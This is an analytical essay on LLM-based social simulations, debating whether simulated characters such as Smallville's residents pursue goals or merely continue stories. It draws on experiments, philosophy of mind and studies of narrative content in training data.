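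The evaluators ranked answers by believability, and a well-written fictional character is believable too. The crowdworkers had watched the replay and inspected the memory list, yet they ranked below a program with no access to plans or reflections, which suggests that knowing the facts wasn't enough to win. They weren't professional writers, and four of the 25 had to be replaced because their answers were incoherent or out of character. Even so, answers probably earned credit for being fluent and detailed.

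The agents invented some of the detail. Isabella's memories recorded that Sam was running for mayor, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. The model supplied that detail based on what candidates usually do. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*.

### The model writes the records too

Every model-run version of the agents in Park and colleagues' interviews used GPT-3.5, with the same tendencies from its training. Removing parts of the agents' memory and planning made their answers less believable, which is good evidence that those parts matter. But because the model was the same in every version, the comparison can't show how much of the plot came from the model itself.

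The language model also writes the agents' plans and reflections. Eddy's day plan is a completion about what a music student does on a Wednesday, and Eddy carries it out once the program has stored it. Similarly, the reflection "Klaus is dedicated to his research" is the kind of line that appears in a character sketch, and the program keeps feeding it back to the model. Planning may even strengthen the story-completion prior, since the model outlines the day before it writes the scenes, and an agent can follow a familiar outline for hours.

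*Too Human to Model* (2025), a critique of social simulation with language models, describes the same thing from the modeller's side. Its example is a hundred agents who talk once a year about whether to adopt a new technology. By default, two agents talking in the fifth year would not refer to the first four. The modeller therefore has to label their history with dates, put it into the prompts and tell the agents to use it, and so becomes a "narrative editor". In an older kind of simulation, the number of past adopters would be a variable.

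Memory and story completion explain different parts of a plot. The best defence of the engineering explanation is that, although the model writes every line, bringing several characters to one place at one time requires stored state. If the researchers had given Isabella an intention to meet twelve people in the pharmacy at 3:40 on a Tuesday, no familiar story would have helped, but the memory list would have stored the appointment just as it stored the party. On this view, stored state explains why the guests arrive together, but it explains much less about why the occasion is so often a party, a romance or a feud.

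In *IMPACT*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran a simulation with parts removed, which Park and colleagues had avoided doing. They simulated a household in ancient Pompeii, where ten characters running on GPT-5.4 get through a five-hour dinner with a garden visit, a dancer and a ritual at the shrine. Each character's plan is a series of milestones with conditions. For example, the host can't move on from dinner to the dancing until the dancer is in the room. In one run she was waiting elsewhere, so he sent a servant to ask for her, and once the servant had passed on the request, the program activated the performance that was already in her plan.

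When Liu and colleagues stopped characters from sending requests, or removed the step that writes an accepted request into the recipient's plan, the evening never finished. This shows less than it seems to, because milestones hold a character back until a condition is met, and removing the means of meeting it was bound to leave characters stuck. In a simpler version without milestones, the guests were given the host's timetable and everyone followed the clock. That dinner finished, but the 37 people who watched clips rated it lowest on all five scales, with the largest drop for how the characters got past a hold-up. However, a shared timetable is also stored state, and it was enough to get ten characters through dinner.

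### How much memory a society needs

If a timetable can do this, much of Smallville's architecture may be unnecessary. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) say they think plain action logs are enough to produce rich social dynamics in small settings. They cite an earlier experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Leviathan*, in which nine characters running on GPT-3.5 can farm, trade, rob or donate. Each character has a text log of the last 30 actions that involved him, but no reflections, plans or retrieval scores.

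In Dai and colleagues' simulation, a robbery victim can resist or concede, and conceding makes the robber his permanent superior. In all four baseline runs, every character ended up under a single ruler, in one run by day 21. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39% of actions before there was a ruler to 4% afterwards. Dai and colleagues named the study after Hobbes, and the outcome reads like an illustration of his book, which argues that people would give up their freedom to a sovereign to escape a war of all against all.

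A single ruler took longer to emerge when the log was shorter. With only the previous day in memory, it took more than 90 days on average, or never happened. Over 83 runs, the correlation between the length of memory and the time to a single ruler was −0.38, so memory length accounts for roughly 15% of the variation. Memory probably matters because characters are instructed to concede only if they are sure they would rarely win a fight, and they can't be sure of that without a record of their fights.

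The simulation's code also stores memory outside the log. It permanently records who has submitted to whom and transfers a loser's subordinates to the winner, so the number of independent characters can only fall, and the process can end only with one ruler. Characters who have forgotten last week's events still live under the hierarchy those events produced. This is partly why thirty lines of text were enough to produce the behaviour.

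Hansen and colleagues tested memory in their own game, in which five small models spend energy on every token they produce and earn it back by answering exam questions. Normally each character sees its last ten rounds, and the characters recommend moves to one another before choosing a question. Without any memory, they could no longer see how often hard questions had gone wrong, and the share of hard questions they attempted rose from 38.1% to 56.6% when they competed and from 36.1% to 58.3% when they cooperated. Removing memory hardly changed how often two characters picked the same question, but removing the discussion raised such clashes from 12.8 to 21.0 per run in the competitive game and from 8.6 to 21.4 in the cooperative one. The study had only five runs per setting, but it is plausible that characters can divide up current work by talking and need a record to learn from past results.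 Isabella's party needed both, because the characters talked about it the day before.

Psychologists call remembering to do something later prospective memory. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) tests it in software assistants, which have to act at the right moment on something they learned earlier. Making the assistant discard its pending intentions at every new event lowered a score that penalises both missed and superfluous actions by only about two points. Replacing the evidence linked to each intention with the most recent evidence lowered the score by 8.45 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than doubled false alarms. A simulated agent's note to go to the café at five may therefore matter less than its record of who is giving the party and why.

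Extra planning machinery doesn't reliably help either. *AIvilization v0* (2026) compares full and simplified planners in runs with 80 agents. On one task, agents with the full planner reached an education score of 20.90, against 6.39 and 4.10 with the two simplified versions. On another, a simplified planner did slightly better on both education and money. In *CitySim* (2025), a simulation of city life, removing the planner made the agents less human-like, but so did removing their personas, which sharply lowered every score. A persona only tells the model what sort of person's story to continue, so it isn't memory in the sense that matters here.

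*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest result for both the engineering explanation and the story explanation to account for, though in different ways. Gong, Yin and colleagues simulated ten characters for 60 days, with six time slots a day. Their program keeps one file on each character's projects, plans and knowledge, and another on the state of the world. It lets characters learn of an event only when news of it could have reached them. For comparison, they had the same model write each day for all the characters together, with the scenario and all the previous days in the prompt. They also tested three variations of this comparison. One added instructions, one wrote each character separately, and one replaced the older days with a summary.

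The elaborate program had no clear advantage in coherence. A model acting as judge gave plain writing 95.9 out of 100 for how plausibly the characters worked together, against 93.3 for the full program, and also scored it slightly higher on whether changes in a character followed from his past. But plain writing was much less varied. Near-duplicates made up 73.5% of its actions, against 22.3% with the full program, and the judge found 3.9 meaningful threads of events per thousand character-slots, against 21.4 with the full program. The variations fell in between, and explicit requests for realistic and diverse days didn't stop the repetition. There was one run per method, the judge was the same model that had written the days, and the thread counts depend on how the judge grouped the actions. Still, the gap in repetition is so large that these limitations are unlikely to account for all of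 it.

All the methods started many new chains of events in the first week, and the differences between them appeared later. Smallville ran for only two days. A current model with the whole history in its prompt might well produce two such days without scores, reflections or plans, though Park and colleagues couldn't have tried this because the full record was too long for their model's prompt. After the first week, the story-completion prior looks much weaker as an explanation for the plots. If models make life more eventful than it is, as the argument from newsworthy husbands predicts, a model left to continue for 60 days should have produced events like feuds and elopements, but it mostly repeated the same day.

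Many of the characters' setbacks came from random selection. Gong and colleagues found that the model preferred actions that succeeded, which let characters finish long projects much too quickly. They had it write several versions of each action, with outcomes from good to bad, and picked one at random. When they continued the simulation from day 60 without the random pick, the share of actions that didn't go as intended fell from 49% to 19%.

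In another continuation, the program could not create new "stage goals", which are entries such as submitting a paper, each with conditions for completion. The model writes these goals as text in a file, and they are put back into its prompt at every slot. Without new ones, characters had no active project in 30% of their slots between days 68 and 74, against 1% in the full system, and a new thread of events lasted 2.0 actions on average instead of 8.7. One character stopped coordinating cover for other people's breaks and just took breaks. The judge's score for consistency rose from 53.6 to 58.5, presumably because characters who do nothing new seldom act out of character.

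## The case that the characters do have goals

A character who reads "submit the paper", works out what is missing and supplies it may well have the goal of submitting the paper, wherever the words came from. Gong and colleagues' characters drifted into idleness when the program stopped adding new goals to a file, but that does not necessarily mean the goals were only text, since many people also work from a list.

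On this view, "it is only continuing a story" and "it has a goal" can both be true, just as a chess program only does arithmetic and is also trying to win its opponent's queen. The arithmetic explains how the program produces its moves, and the goal explains what the moves have in common. The two descriptions conflict only if the first means that anyone who knew the story could predict the next event just as well without mentioning a goal. There are three separate arguments that the goal does help predict events, or at least that story continuation doesn't rule it out.

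### Simulating somebody who wants something

The simulator view has always allowed for characters with goals. The 2022 essay that proposed it argues that a system trained only to predict can simulate agents with any objective, and that these agents can pursue it with any degree of skill up to the limit of the system's own ability.

A good simulation of a character might need to use the character's aim. Sam Moore, for example, is running for mayor in Smallville, and the model has to write what he does next. Whether he would visit undecided neighbours or his friends depends on whether he wants to win or to be applauded, so the model can't write his next act well without using his aim. It also has to use the state of the town, because Sam has no reason to visit a neighbour who has already promised him her vote. No text in the training data describes this town on this morning, so the model can't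 simply repeat an answer. Somewhere between the prompt and the output, it has to combine an aim with some facts to arrive at a means, and if a person did that, we would say he had a goal.

A model doesn't necessarily have to pursue a goal to write a character who seems to pursue one. A novelist who plays chess badly can still write a grandmaster, since the book only needs to report that the opponent resigned. Most text about determined people likewise only has to make them look determined. That is less likely to be enough in a simulation where ordinary code decides what happens. In Emergence World, a character who wants a proposal passed needs other residents to cast votes, and the program counts them. But a model also writes the voters, and a fine speech may win them over for the same reason it wins over crowds in novels.

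People in the training text are also forgetful and often foolish, so a model that could plan a campaign well may still write Sam planning it badly. Sam's blunders would then be weak evidence that he has no goal or that the model plans poorly.

### Predicting a character by what he wants

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to settle such questions without looking inside the system. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it probably believes and wants in its position, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett's controversial claim is that a system this method predicts reliably and in great detail really does have beliefs and wants, with no further inner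 ingredient required.

Isabella Rodriguez does well by this standard. Someone who has never seen a prompt, but assumes that she wants her Valentine's party to succeed, can predict that she will mention it to customers, decorate the café and be there at five. In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts human affairs by charting the physical paths of the people and objects involved. Without the idea of beliefs and desires, the Martian would be amazed when an Earthling's simple prediction came true. An engineer who traced every multiplication inside the model, but did not think of Isabella as having goals, would be similarly amazed by correct predictions of what she does.

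Readers also predict Hamlet's actions by attributing goals to him, and their success doesn't persuade most of them that he exists and wants things. But the text of the play is fixed, so nobody can call off the fencing match to see what he does instead. Anyone running the simulated town can interfere with Isabella's plans, which gives predictions based on her goals many more chances to fail and makes their successes stronger evidence that she has goals.

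Dennett contrasts his view with fatalism, the belief that some outcomes happen whatever people do to avoid them. His example is the appointment in Samarra, an old tale in which a man flees to that city to escape Death and meets him there. Dennett thinks the fatalists are almost right, because patterns in human affairs do assert themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". In real life, these patterns come from people's own beliefs and desires. In a tragedy, however, the fatalists are right, because the hero falls whatever he tries. If a model is continuing a tragedy about Sam, assuming that he wants to be mayor will predict his behaviour for weeks but fail at the climax. Assuming that somebody wants a satisfying downfall would have predicted the climax. An observer can therefore use the intentional stance to judge whether there is a goal, and also to compare how well events are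 predicted by ascribing different wants to a character, an author or another candidate.

The observer has to make the prediction beforehand, because almost any act fits some desire chosen afterwards. After Mira voted for her own removal, anyone could say that she had wanted coherence all along, because her diary mentions it. Some philosophers also ask for more than prediction. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. On a standard like that, a successful forecast of Isabella's evening would be evidence about dispositions at most, and would leave the question of internal representations open.

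### People who act out their own stories

If people also act by continuing stories about themselves, then story continuation doesn't by itself rule out a character having goals. This argument also starts from Dennett (1992), who denied that the self in such a story is real. *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* compares a self to an object's centre of gravity, which is indispensable in physics although it isn't part of the object. Dennett imagines a robot that understands nothing but produces a running story about a fictional character called Gilbert. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes Gilbert being hit with a bat.

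In "The Self as Narrator", collected in *Self to Self* (2020), Velleman points out that such a robot could also keep its life in line with its story. It says "I'm going into the closet" and then goes, partly because it said so. Suppose one routine is steering it to the supply closet for new batteries and another to the library for a professor's book. If the two are about equally strong, the robot will go wherever it says it is going, because its tendency to act out its story strengthens that routine. Velleman concludes that the narrating part of the robot really does decide, and that it decides for reasons, since it chooses the continuation that makes most sense given the robot's circumstances and motives. The hero of the story is then "both fictive and factual", because the robot invents the role and also lives it.

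Velleman's narrator looks for the action that makes most sense, meaning the one his existing motives would best explain. That action need not make a good story, so he has no reason to prefer a disaster to a quiet success. Velleman has in mind many small, disconnected stories, some as short as answering a phone, rather than a plot for a whole life.

Velleman's evidence that people work like this comes from social psychology. People who predict that they will vote turn out at a higher rate than average, though this might only mean that keen voters make such predictions. Experiments that changed how people described themselves are more convincing. Anxious people acted less shyly among strangers when researchers led them to attribute their anxiety to something else, and people retaliated more strongly when researchers led them to think they were angrier.

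Smallville's characters resemble Velleman's robot in that each does what his stored plan describes. Residents who were interested in the party but hadn't written it into their plans for the day stayed at home.

The resemblance fails because Velleman's robot has a battery routine that runs regardless of the story the robot is telling, and Velleman doubts that narration would often override a need like that. Sam has no such routine, because his wants are sentences in the same prompt as everything else. Mira's diary gave coherence as the reason for her vote. In Velleman's robot, some drive to keep going would have weighed against that reason, but for the model writing Mira, only more text did. People do sometimes put consistency above safety. Russian religious dissenters accepted persecution rather than change the number of fingers with which they crossed themselves, but they had to overcome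 a desire for safety to do so.

*Moving Stories*, a philosophical reply to Velleman, would narrow this gap. It proposes to reverse the order of his account, so that people's drive to be rationally consistent rests on an emotional ability to understand and tell stories. If so, stories are more basic to people than Velleman allows, but the emotions that structure them would still have no obvious counterpart in Sam.

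*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes human decisions in general as pattern completion. In its model, a person in effect asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation, and a predictor that works like a language model supplies the answers. If Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana, the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she eats the banana. In this model, goals such as making money or becoming famous follow from the role a person is playing, and once active they steer what she does next.

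The theory doesn't include a reward, meaning a number that people try to make as large as possible. To show that the theory loses no predictive power without one, Leibo and colleagues imagine a text that states that the goal of a game is to maximise some quantity, describes the current state of play, and asks what the player does. A sufficiently powerful predictor will name the move most likely to maximise the quantity. Pattern completion can therefore match the predictions of any theory in which people maximise rewards. Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory is simpler than reward theories, partly because it can explain where tastes come from, but they don't claim that it fits the data better.

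The construction also shows that a system that only continues text could pursue a goal as persistently as any other system, but it works because somebody wrote the goal into the opening line. Leibo and colleagues' model of people is also weak evidence that people resemble simulated characters, since they based it partly on Smallville's agents. They say they judge the theory by its usefulness and aren't describing how humans "really are".

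In *Against Narrativity*, the philosopher Galen Strawson rejects both the claim that people naturally experience their lives as stories and the claim that they ought to. He distinguishes Diachronic people, who feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the future, from Episodic people, who don't. He counts himself among the Episodic and says he has no sense of his life as a narrative. He thinks the claim that life is a narrative becomes trivial if making coffee counts as one just because it involves doing things in the right order.

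Strawson would presumably say the same about Velleman's phone calls. But a small story isn't trivial if telling it changes what the person does, as the experiment on shyness suggests it can. *Spectator to One's Own Life* objects that Strawson's case rests on his report of his own experience, and that a life like the one he describes would probably be psychologically fragmented. Lukić (2024) argues that Strawson offers no valid alternative to the narrative account of identity.

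Even if Strawson is right, he has shown only that people can have goals without a life story. The argument from people rests on the weaker claim that someone can act out a story and also have a goal. But Strawson's Episodic people get things done, so something other than a story must sustain their aims, and it isn't clear that a simulated character has anything else that could do this.

### Whose goal it would be

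Leibo and colleagues suppose that when a person retrieves a memory often enough, her predictor absorbs it, and it then shapes her behaviour without having to come to mind. This could keep a person's aims going. Smallville's model never changed in this way, so Sam's candidacy could influence him only when the program put it into the prompt or something else there suggested it. A character's goal may therefore last only as long as the text favours it, as Gong and colleagues' idle characters illustrate.

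People also lose goals when they forget an errand or move away from the friends who encouraged them. So it is useful to compare how much support a goal needs. A character's candidacy is more like a human goal if it persists with only one line in a long memory list than if it needs a reminder in every prompt and a neighbour who keeps asking about it.

An author's aim, unlike a character's, concerns the whole text, and it would show in events that no character intends, such as a rival turning up at the worst possible moment. The essay that proposed the simulator view describes fictional characters as acting like agents while an implied author, whose intentions are unrelated to theirs, controls the story. The model might foil a character for the sake of the story. For example, it can easily predict a villain's downfall through overconfidence.

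A novelist's aim always overrides the characters' aims, because the novelist controls everything. Control of a simulated town is more divided. Leibo and colleagues compare such worlds to a group writing a screenplay, in which each actor handles one character and a director handles the rest. When code does the director's work, as it mostly does in Emergence World, it applies the same rules whether the story is a comedy or a tragedy. An author's aim could then override Sam's only through the choices the model writes for residents, for instance by having Sam insult the one voter he needs. That would be hard to spot, because real candidates also insult voters they need.

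A goal of the model itself would have to persist across personas and stories. Sam's wish to be mayor doesn't qualify, since the same model would write an opponent's campaign just as readily. The post-trained model's preference in Marks and colleagues' coin experiment is a better candidate, since no character in that text could control the toss. Pretraining gives a model no obvious reason to acquire a goal of its own, but post-training can reward it for results. The model's own goals, if it has any, therefore need not resemble those of any character it writes.

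### A cancelled election

Suppose a notice on Smallville's town hall announces that the mayoral election is cancelled, with no new date. Sam could be a goal-holder, whose only aim is to become mayor. He could be a story-continuer, for whom the model writes whatever usually comes next in a text about a man like him. Or he could be a narrator in Velleman's sense, who has several motives (he wants to be mayor, likes his neighbours and is tired) and tends to do what makes sense given those motives and what he has said about himself.

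| What happens | Goal-holder | Story-continuer | Velleman-style narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice goes up | Protests and asks for a new date | Protests, probably with a speech | Says he will go to the town hall, and goes |
| A clerk mentions that the council will appoint anyone who files a form | Files the form | Probably keeps protesting | Files the form |
| The same offer, after Sam has publicly vowed to accept the office only from voters | Files the form | Keeps the vow, or breaks it and pays for it | Hesitates, and may refuse |
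| Nobody mentions the election for two weeks | Keeps looking for a way in | Moves on to another storyline | Carries on if he still wants the office, or gives it up for a reason |

On the first day all three behave alike, because a protest is the sensible way to get a cancelled election reinstated, the next scene in most stories about a cancelled election, and what anyone would expect of a man who has told the whole town he is running.

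Filing the form gets Sam the office, so a character with that goal would file it. Velleman's narrator would file it too, because wanting to be mayor explains doing so. A story about a wronged candidate would more naturally continue with a rally or the discovery of a plot than with a dull form, so this choice separates story completion from the other two accounts. The public vow then separates the narrator from the goal-holder. Someone who cares only about the office would disregard the vow unless breaking it would cost him the appointment. For the narrator, the vow is part of the account of himself that he tends to live up to. He may still file the form if his wish for the office is much stronger than his other motives, since on Velleman's view narration only decides between motives of similar strength.

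These predictions depend on which story the model is continuing. In a story about an underdog who finds a forgotten rule, the story-continuer files the form at once. The prediction about the two weeks of silence has a similar problem. If the program keeps retrieving "Sam is running for mayor" and putting it into the prompt, the story-continuer may persist as long as the goal-holder does. An experiment that blocks a character's plan to test whether he has goals would have to control both the story and the memory.

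The example also assumes that we know what Sam wants. If he really had a goal, and wanted to be mayor in order to repair the park, he might give up on becoming mayor on the first afternoon and start repairing the park. The log could look exactly like a story in which the candidate learns what really matters.

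## What models have learned about stories, and whether it reaches their actions

Sam Moore can act out a story about a wronged candidate only if the model that writes him has learned how such stories go and that knowledge affects his actions as well as the fiction the model writes on request. Most of the evidence concerns written fiction, because asking a model for a story is much easier than putting it in a situation and counting its actions.

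### How much of the training text tells a story

Pretraining text contains less narrative than one might guess. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) studied Dolma, an open collection of more than three trillion tokens of web pages, news, books, Reddit posts and encyclopedia articles. Annotators rated about 400 three-sentence passages on eleven features of narrative, such as how much a passage shows events through a character's eyes, how central a conflict is, and whether one event causes another. The researchers then had a language model label 25,000 more passages, trained two small classifiers on those labels, and ran the classifiers on about 13 million passages.

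Five of the features concern characters' points of view, emotions, thoughts, changes and conflicts. These averaged close to 1 on a scale from 1 ("not central") to 5 ("extremely central"), even though three quarters of the sample came from passages that an earlier classifier had judged likely to be narrative. Most web text seems to have dates and places but no characters whose thoughts a reader can follow. Johnson and colleagues warn that their exact proportions don't carry over to the whole collection, which presumably contains a smaller share of narrative.

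The Allen Institute for AI has made the training data for its OLMo 3 model public. Hamilton and Mimno report in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) that about 33 million of the 3.89 billion pretraining documents are labelled "Literature". That is under one per cent, though a novel counts as one document however long it is.

The stories are concentrated in certain sources. Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, both score high for point of view and conflict. So models probably learned about feuds partly from online complaints about flatmates.

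The story explanation also relies on biographies, which are harder to isolate in these figures. Wikipedia contains many of them, and its profile is the reverse of Reddit's, strong on when things happened and weak on conflict and point of view. If its biographies resemble its other articles, a model learns more from them about the usual order of events in a life (school, office, death) than about how a romance goes wrong. This is a guess, because the scores cover all of Wikipedia.

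An experiment in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) suggests that language models learn things from novels that they don't learn as well from an encyclopedia. Researchers trained two copies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, on two billion words each. One copy was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on Wikipedia and novels. The Wikipedia-only copy did better overall on a test made from Wikipedia text, but the copy trained with novels was better at predicting words such as "you" and "could". It was also better at following who people are and how long they persist in a text, which Wikipedia's many biographies had evidently not taught as well. BERT is tiny by current standards and would not be used to run an agent simulation.

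### Removing the parts that respond to stories

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for traces that stories leave inside a model. They studied GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which had only been pretrained.

They gave each of 13,530 short texts from 18 genres a "narrativity" score, the average of three ratings from 1 to 5 for the prominence of characters, the ordering of events and the vividness of the setting. A language model supplied the ratings, which agreed well with human ones. They then searched each model for parts whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with this score. The most useful parts were "features", which a second network finds by splitting a model's internal activity into many separate signals. Between 0.1% and 0.6% of the features met the threshold.

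Finally, they switched those features off and had the models predict 394 other texts that people had rated for narrativity. Prediction got worse mainly on the story-like texts. The correlation between a text's narrativity and the drop in prediction quality was 0.83 for GPT-2-Small, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama. When they switched off the same number of randomly chosen features, the correlation was 0.07 or less.

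The removal also changed what the models wrote. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama wrote about a rider who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. Without the features that respond most to characters, it answered the same request with advice beginning "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience". The writing and question tests excluded GPT-2-Small because its output was too poor.

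| Effect of switching features off | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for characters in the text written (1 to 5): story features off | −1.86 | −1.53 |
| The same rating: random features off | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| Rating for the ordering of events: story features off | −1.40 | −1.20 |
| The same rating: random features off | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| Choosing the ending of a short English story, relative to random removal | −9.1 points | −6.4 points |
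| Questions about events in personal blogs, relative to random removal | −2.8 points | −1.6 points |
| Elementary science questions, relative to random removal | +2.6 points | −0.3 points |

Of the tests, the one with story endings is the closest to a small-scale test of a story-completion prior. A model reads the first four sentences of a story and has to give the sensible ending a higher probability than the wrong one. With nothing removed, Gemma got 82.7% right and Llama 85.0%. The removal lowered these scores much more than it lowered scores on the science questions, so it didn't simply make the models worse at everything. In Russian, Chinese and Hindi, however, only Gemma did clearly worse, which suggests that Llama's knowledge of stories in those languages is stored elsewhere in the model.

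Liu and colleagues found that switching off only the features tied to characters disrupted the order of events more than switching off the features tied to events. In both models, the order of events seems to depend heavily on the presence of a character who can act. This fits the argument that a model needs a character's aim in order to write his next move, though a feature that responds to people is very different from one that represents what a particular person wants.

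The study has other limits. Automatic descriptions of some of the selected features mention only punctuation and the ends of sentences, so part of what the researchers removed may have been the style of storytelling. The models are small, and none of the tests involved acting in a world. Still, the results show that a model with no post-training has learned something specific about stories and uses it to complete them.

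### The marks of machine-written fiction

Post-trained models often reuse the same few words in their stories. Hamilton and Mimno gave five bare requests, such as "Write a story", to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, repeating each request 1,000 times per model. Of the resulting 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

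None of this is typical of human fiction. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the machine stories as in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, and it was nearly as rare in the web fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data. Hamilton and Mimno also examined the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data and found that only 3,053 contained any of the eleven words. The proportion rose with each stage of post-training, from 3.0% in the examples of good answers to 8.0% in the preferred answers from comparisons and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

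The lighthouse keeper turns up more often in preference data, but still far too rarely for frequency alone to explain his dominance. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small set of examples can have a disproportionate effect when the training method is powerful. They speculate that post-training steers models away from the fan fiction and adult content that make up much of the other story data, leaving inoffensive characters such as clockmakers. They could check this only in OLMo 3, because the other companies don't publish their data.

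Stories by language models resemble one another in their narratives as well as their names. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories on request, along with popular replies of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. A judge then read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. On 100 such comparisons, two groups of human judges agreed 86% of the time. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a human and another model, the human judges picked the other model's story in 91.1% of their judgements.

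An automatic method extended this to 53,240 comparisons. When the first story was a model's and one of the candidates was human, the method picked the human story as most similar only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time, depending on the model. People's stories, by contrast, seldom resembled one another. Even when the first story was human, the method picked a second human story in only 30.8% of the comparisons that included one. Telling the models to make each new story as different as possible from the earlier ones did little to change the pattern.

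*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), by Tian, Huang and colleagues, already showed the direction that machine plots took. They gave GPT-4 the openings of little-known films, with names and other identifying details changed, and had it write the rest of each plot. The films did not have to be good. Sixteen people with a background in English or story analysis then marked the arcs and turning points in 440 human and machine plots.

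| Arc | Human plots | GPT-4 plots |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

More than half of GPT-4's plots had a hero who gets into trouble and gets out again, which was also the most common arc in the human plots. The major setback and the climax came earlier than in the human plots, and the hero suffered less. Tian and colleagues suggest that post-training taught the model to be positive, but they didn't test this. They used a 2023 GPT-4, so the exact shares are out of date. If current models still lean the same way, a simulated town should have more reconciliations than arson, which makes Emergence World harder to explain by story priors than Smallville.

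*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that models carry a stock of plots. It adapts the scheme of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who reduced fairy tales to a fixed sequence of 31 events, such as a prohibition and its violation. The adapted scheme has 34 events suited to Chinese web novels. The paper reports that machine-written stories stick to rigid templates of such events. Yet of the seven models asked to label the events in human-written passages, the best two reached an accuracy of only 0.364. Labelling events is a narratologist's job, so this result counts against Nardo's description of a language model as a structural narratologist. It doesn't refute Nardo, since a person can follow the grammar of a language without being able to name its parts, and the test used only two passages with ten events between them.

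In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six models choose 20 elements for a story from a list of 200. The models picked elements of style, such as tone and narrative voice, 1.78 times as often as events, and picked characters about as often as events. If this preference carried over to simulated towns, a model might do more to make Mira's diary sound like a novel than to make her life follow the plot of one. But choosing from a list is an odd way to write, and the models might not show the same preference when writing an actual story.

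### Pretraining or post-training

The removal experiment and the lighthouses are evidence about different things. Pretraining alone gave Gemma and Llama enough knowledge of stories to choose a sensible ending. Post-training probably narrowed the range of stories that models tell, as OLMo 3's data suggest, but the evidence is incomplete.

D K and Hatzel come closest to a direct comparison, because they tested one model, OLMo 3 7B, at three points in post-training. After the first stage, which trains on examples of good answers, its stories resembled one another less than those of any other model in the study, though still far more than people's stories did. Raising the randomness of its word choice made its stories more varied at this point, but had almost no effect after the later stages, which train on preferences and rewards. The researchers left out the pretrained model because it didn't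 write coherent stories or keep to the word limit.

The "prior" in the story explanation may be two things that favor different plots. Farrell and Nardo described a stock of stories from the pretraining text, including tragedies and feuds. A simulated town runs on a post-trained model, which prefers gentler and much less varied stories when it writes freely. A persona like Flora's could override those preferences and bring out a thriller, just as a user who asks for a tragedy usually gets one. So what a model writes when asked only to "Write a story" is a poor guide to what it will do with a detailed persona and a list of tools.

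### One investigation dressed as three

An experiment on actions has to separate the effect of the story from that of the situation, because a doctor and a computer technician behave differently partly because their problems differ. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) therefore built three text games with the same underlying structure. In one, a student investigates a disease outbreak on a tropical island. In another, a support engineer traces a computer fault, and in the third, a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

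Each game has four stages, in which the player works out the kind of problem, the specific culprit, its source or location, and the remedy or method. There are six locations and seven scenarios. At each turn the player can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move. No source can be used twice within a stage, so the player has to be selective. Between stages the program clears everything from the prompt except the answer just reached.

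The researchers wrote ten personas of about 80 words each, describing ways of learning, such as a careful reader, a quick guesser and someone who prefers conversation. They ran each persona through each of the seven scenarios three times, in all three games and with three models (Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B), for a total of 1,890 sessions.

To compare the influence of the story with that of the persona, Wang and colleagues used a measure called eta squared:

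η² = variation between the averages of the groups / total variation

η² for the game would be 0 if players in the three games read equally often on average, and 1 if the game alone determined how often each player read. For reading, talking and testing, η² was between 5 and 31 times as large for the game as for the persona. Moving was an exception in one model, Llama, where η² was slightly larger for the persona (0.25) than for the game (0.21).

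All three models talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the mansion. A simple classifier given only sixteen numbers describing a session, such as the share of reading and the number of places visited, identified the game at least 99.7% of the time. It identified the persona in 24.6% to 41.3% of sessions, compared with 10% for guessing.

The computer game has five characters and the other two games have seven, while the mansion has fifteen documents and the others have twelve. These small differences may help the classifier, because several of the numbers it uses are fractions of what was available. But they can't explain the main result, because talking made up 28.6% of acts in the disease game and 6.2% in the computer game, a far bigger drop than two missing characters would produce.

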